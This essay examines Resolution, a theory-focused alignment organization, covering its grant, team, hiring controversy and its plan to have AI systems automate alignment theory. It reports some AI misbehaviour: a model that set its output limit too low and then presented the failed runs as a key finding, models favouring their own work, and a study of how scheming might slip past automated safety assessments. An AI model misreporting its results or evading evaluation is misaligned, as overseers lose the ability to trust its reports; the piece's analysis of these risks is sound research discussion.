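In June 2026, several people who had run the Alignment Project left to start a research organization with Timaeus, the nonprofit that applies singular learning theory to alignment. They called the new organization Sequent and later renamed it Resolution. Geoffrey Irving had been the institute's chief scientist, and his co-founder Daniel Murfet had given up a tenured post in mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. Resolution aims to employ the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, and its founders say no large alignment organization has specialized in theory before.

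Resolution at first hoped to raise between \$100 million and \$150 million. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, granted it \$160 million, of which \$52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. Resolution says the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Much of the money will go on computing, since Resolution plans to have AI systems do a large part of the research. MIRI spent between \$5.4 million and \$7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, so the grant is more than four times its total spending over those five years.

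Agent foundations will share the grant with Resolution's other research areas. The agent foundations team is Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. Gillen describes their work as a continuation of MIRI's, with current projects on concepts (building on Eisenstat's theory of condensation), trust between agents, and better foundations for game theory. Demski and Garrabrant lost their jobs at MIRI two years earlier and now do similar research at Resolution, which has much more money than MIRI.

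Gillen joined Resolution with reservations. He considers work to delay or stop the race to superintelligence generally more important than technical safety research, including his own. He also worried that automating alignment research might make AI more capable in general, though his best guess is that Resolution will avoid this. The team doesn't want people to assume from its joining that it endorses everything else that happens there.

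### One large organization in place of several small ones

Dependence on a single big funder dates back to at least 2020, when Open Philanthropy supplied most of MIRI's donations. Now one organization, Resolution, also employs many of the people who hold competing views about which theory to pursue. Its founders see this as an advantage. They argue that if separate groups exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they will have about six exchanges. In one building they could have hundreds, and someone working on learning theory might supply the missing piece of a supervision method.

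A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Shared assumptions can mislead a field, as when physicists in the late 1800s spent decades looking for the ether because nearly all of them took absolute rest for granted. On this view, the field most needs people who think differently from one another, and daily contact could make them think more alike.

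Resolution criticizes AI companies for concentrating their safety research on too few approaches. It plans to give a handful of research directors substantial control over their own teams' direction, culture and hiring, which should protect variety in day-to-day work. But the directors all report to Irving, and for now the whole organization relies on Coefficient Giving for funding. MIRI's team also had years of freedom to choose its problems, but that freedom did not protect it when its sponsors changed their minds.

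Richard Ngo doubts that Resolution will tolerate enough disagreement. By his account, it offered him a job in agent foundations in 2026, then withdrew the offer because it feared his public political opinions would make it harder to recruit other researchers. Ngo reports that Irving said he would have done the same over equivalent left-wing opinions. One commenter thought Resolution was right to worry about how staff and partners would react. Ngo credited Resolution for making the offer at all and for taking deep theories of intelligence seriously, but he now expects it to be a worse place for open-ended thought. He also fears, as Gillen does, that its automation work will speed up AI capabilities, and he does not recommend working there. The hiring dispute is weaker evidence about Resolution's research, since an employer can be cautious about public controversy and still let its theorists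 disagree about agents.

Resolution does not currently plan to hire researchers who need substantial mentoring, and its founders admit that this may unintentionally reduce opportunities for people starting out. It is also recruiting experienced people who are needed to found other new groups, at salaries well above what nonprofits and universities usually pay. Gillen's team hopes to take on interns and junior researchers, but only after it has hired more experienced ones.

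Resolution's founders suggest posts like postdoctoral fellowships for young researchers with ideas of their own, and the grant includes a small budget for funding others. Paying a fellow for ten weeks at Dovetail's rate costs about £7,000, so 1% of the \$108 million that Resolution is certain to receive would pay more than a hundred fellows for that long. Finding people to teach them would be harder than paying them. Altair reported being unable to keep up with the technical work of four fellows at once, and found that newcomers needed about three months to learn the subject before they could contribute.

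## Short timelines and automated research

Training people in agent foundations takes months and developing a theory takes years, and superintelligent AI may arrive sooner than that. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he thought two to three years was the most likely timescale. If he is right, a theory that needs ten years will come too late to help the people who build the first such systems.

Some people who do this work accept the argument. Gillen applies it to most AI safety work, including his own, and it is one of his reasons for prioritizing delay. He still sees value in working gradually toward the knowledge needed for alignment.

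These positions are compatible, because a delay would give slow research time to produce results. Someone who sees a 20% chance of having eight more years should value an eight-year project at a fifth of its usual value, not at zero. The same discount applies to any slow safety research. The argument from short timelines therefore supports campaigning for delay at least as much as it supports switching from theory to experiments.

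Irving's forecast depends on models soon becoming good at planning, judgement and other tasks whose results are hard to check. He expects companies to achieve this by collecting more and more training data, and thinks these skills lag behind mathematics and programming by less than several years. His interviewer suggested that getting enough data on tasks such as running a company might take ten years, and Irving agreed that it could. Theorists need good judgement too, so models that acquire it may be able to help develop the theory, but if they acquire it quickly, there will be little time to use that help. Slower progress would give people more time to develop the theory themselves.

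### The case for automating theory

Resolution bases its plans on the possibility that AI can do much of the theoretical work. Its founders' argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Frontier models can now make real progress in mathematics, and they program well enough to run experiments.
2. The main difficulty in automating research is telling real progress from apparent progress.
3. Proofs and experiments are two different filters for screening out false progress.
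4. With better filters, each person can supervise more AI research, so work that combines theory and experiments allows more automation than experiments alone.

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good. A filter that passes every good idea and a tenth of the bad ones leaves 10 good ideas and 99 bad ones, so about one in eleven is good. A second filter of the same quality leaves 10 good ideas and about 10 bad ones, so about half the ideas that reach a human reviewer are good. But the second filter helps only if it catches mistakes that the first one misses.

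Proofs also provide a clear training signal, since a computer can check whether a formal proof is correct. Resolution's founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but they acknowledge that their theorems will be about toy models, so experiments could always add to their confidence.

Their main mathematical example for this argument was a result that OpenAI published in May 2026. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* describes it as a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946.

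The evidence has since become much stronger. In November, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026). djbinder also counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

Some of these results were inexpensive and produced in bulk. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) discuss OpenAI's October release of results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to a model. They estimate that each result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly \$100 to \$1,000. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model could do more than find exceptions.

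There is therefore no longer any serious doubt that models can make real progress in mathematics. If agent theorists can state a conjecture precisely, a model may be able to settle it with little effort. The field already has some problems of this kind, such as Dovetail's suggested extension of the world-model theorem and the open questions about condensation.

### What a proof checker cannot grade

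The unit distance conjecture is about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles with a common side. People agree on what would count as an answer for a million points, even though they may not know it, but they have no such agreement about the question "What is an agent?"

Even famous mathematical problems sometimes need clarifying before anyone can solve them. Paul Erdős stated some of his problems ambiguously, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each for his online list, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what mathematicians meant. About 42% of OpenAI's October results came with complete Lean proofs,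 but when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, people still had to compare the formal statements with the original problems. In agent foundations, this comparison is often impossible because there is no agreed original problem.

In John Wentworth's example of a device that leaks secrets by radio, a proof checker would accept a proof that the square of the secret number has zero correlation with the number, although the square reveals about 0.92 of the secret's 1.58 bits. The proof is correct, but zero correlation is the wrong definition of security. An experiment that measured only correlation would also miss the leak, so proof checking and experiment would not be independent filters. A checker would also accept Rohin Shah's proof that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but that proof does not help anyone find a dangerous goal.

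Resolution accepts that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models do not yet have the research judgement of the best people. Irving therefore hopes that people will look for definitions, at least at first, while models turn each one into conjectures, try to prove or refute the conjectures, and run numerical experiments.

This could make deconfusion much faster. Logical induction was convincing partly because so many desirable properties followed from one definition, and a model might test a new definition against a similar list overnight. But the definitions themselves would still take time. If models do a share $p$ of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of

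$$S=\frac{1}{1-p}$$

If proofs and calculations make up 40% of the work, automating them would still leave six years of a ten-year programme. To finish in three years, models would have to do at least 70% of the work. This estimate may understate the benefit, because researchers who get quick answers can abandon bad definitions sooner.

Irving also hopes the missing definitions are fairly simple, in which case strong theorists might make progress in six months or a year. He points out that few people have tried to find them, and says the outlook would be bad if alignment needed decades of deep theory. His hope is more plausible for new subjects, such as how a model's persona changes during training, than for the definition of agency, which MIRI's researchers worked on for about a decade.

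### How well models do research

In 2026, Wentworth described how he and his colleague David Lorell use language models in their theoretical work. Lorell tried to hand something to a model about once a day. Wentworth found the models most useful as an improved search engine for known facts, and they had recently begun to speed up programming greatly. Occasionally they combined a few known facts into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. He found them almost always useless for anything new, because they strung together relevant-sounding words that made no sense.

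Someone asked whether the newer models Fable and Sol were any better at original theory, and was told it was still unclear. The models had clearly improved at things that earlier models already did fairly well. This is based on two people's experience, and companies have released stronger models since.

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on a wider range of work, using tasks that its own staff do. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks than on tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

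Hong's November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, higher than GPT-6.2 Astra. In research tasks, however, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This last weakness is particularly bad for automated theory, because a model has to recognize which of its candidate definitions is better.

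*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could invent a machine learning technique as good as one human researchers had recently published. The agents' best attempts achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

None of these tests involved agent foundations, so they are indirect evidence. But together with Wentworth's account, they suggest that models are much better at solving problems than at deciding which problems or concepts matter. One sceptic objects to treating "mathematics research" as a single skill. Programming includes both building a routine web application and inventing a new algorithm, and a system that can do one may not be able to do the other. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was far from routine, but it answered a question that Riemann had posed in 1859.

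As of early December 2026, AI has produced no well-known result in agent foundations, though Gillen's team joined Resolution partly to try using AI to speed up its research. Gillen says it is unclear how much this will help. If papers on agents begin to multiply, their number will not be a good measure of progress. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) notes that mathematicians' submissions of new papers had doubled in some areas in less than a year, but that the value of the AI contributions was hard to judge.

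### Errors that people do not catch

Irving also co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) with colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps to establish that the next is safe. It argues that even if the AIs doing the research are not trying to sabotage it, the result could be a convincing safety assessment that is catastrophically wrong.

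They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where experts may disagree about what counts as success. Human judgement is systematically flawed on some fuzzy tasks, such as judging what an experiment on a small model implies about a superintelligence. If developers train models on people's approval of such work, the remaining mistakes will tend to be those that people don't notice. Some may be unlike the mistakes humans make. For example, an AI doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.

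The same problem could affect definitions of agency. A model trained to propose definitions that theorists like could learn to produce elegant ones with flaws that theorists tend to miss. It could then prove hundreds of correct theorems about these definitions, making them look better supported than they are.

Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people combine evidence. Suppose we start with even odds that a new system is scheming, and ten papers each double the odds that it is not. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming is about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, and we think there is a 10% chance that it is false and the papers are worthless. The chance of scheming is then

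$$0.9\times 0.001+0.1\times 0.5\approx 5\%$$

This is about fifty times higher, even though no paper contains a reasoning mistake. Ten theorems that share a definition of "agent" would have the same weakness.

In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the developers of the Go program AlphaGo trained versions that appeared superhuman when playing against themselves but lost badly to a human. The developers noticed and fixed the problem. If they had made a comparable mistake about whether a superintelligence was safe, they might not have had a chance to fix it.

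A theory of agents could reduce this risk if it let people replace some fuzzy judgements with proofs. But someone would still have to judge whether the theory's assumptions hold for the system, and Bowkis and colleagues regard that kind of judgement as one of the hardest to supervise.

### Value without a finished theory

Agent foundations could still be useful on a short timescale if it helps people direct automated research. Bowkis and colleagues list choosing research directions among the tasks that are important and hard to supervise. Someone who has spent years on failed definitions of agency may quickly recognize when an AI's proposal repeats an old mistake. Irving thinks the field's work on systems that reason about themselves could also inform other approaches, including methods in which models supervise one another.

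This would require people to understand what the models produce. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas behind OpenAI's 372 results could use them to do many new things. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy for AI to do the understanding and applying as well. Leaving that to AI would be a poor choice for deconfusion, which is meant to let people think clearly about whether an AI is safe.

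It is not yet clear that experienced theorists are good at directing AI research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI agents the records of a research project that finished after their training data ends, and comparing how well the agents and people continue it. Researchers could run this test with a theory such as condensation, and see whether guidance from agent theorists leads the models to better definitions.

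The theory could also provide evidence that alignment is hard. Resolution counts this as a success, alongside finding methods that work. Its founders originally said they "might need to yell" if they found only obstacles, but Irving now thinks they should publish obstacles as they find them. He cites complexity theory, where three of the best-known results rule out whole classes of methods for settling the P versus NP problem, so researchers who know them can avoid wasting time on those methods.

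Finding an obstacle could be useful even if nobody has time to overcome it. Irving thinks AI companies should already be slowing down, and that agreement among fewer than ten people might be enough to make them do so. A clear proof that a company's planned method fails in a simple case might persuade some of those people, but only if the simple case resembled the systems being built. Elliott Thornley's shutdown theorems, for example, are precise, but David Thorstad objects that real agents need not satisfy their assumptions. AI can help prove more such theorems, but people will still have to argue about whether the assumptions are right.
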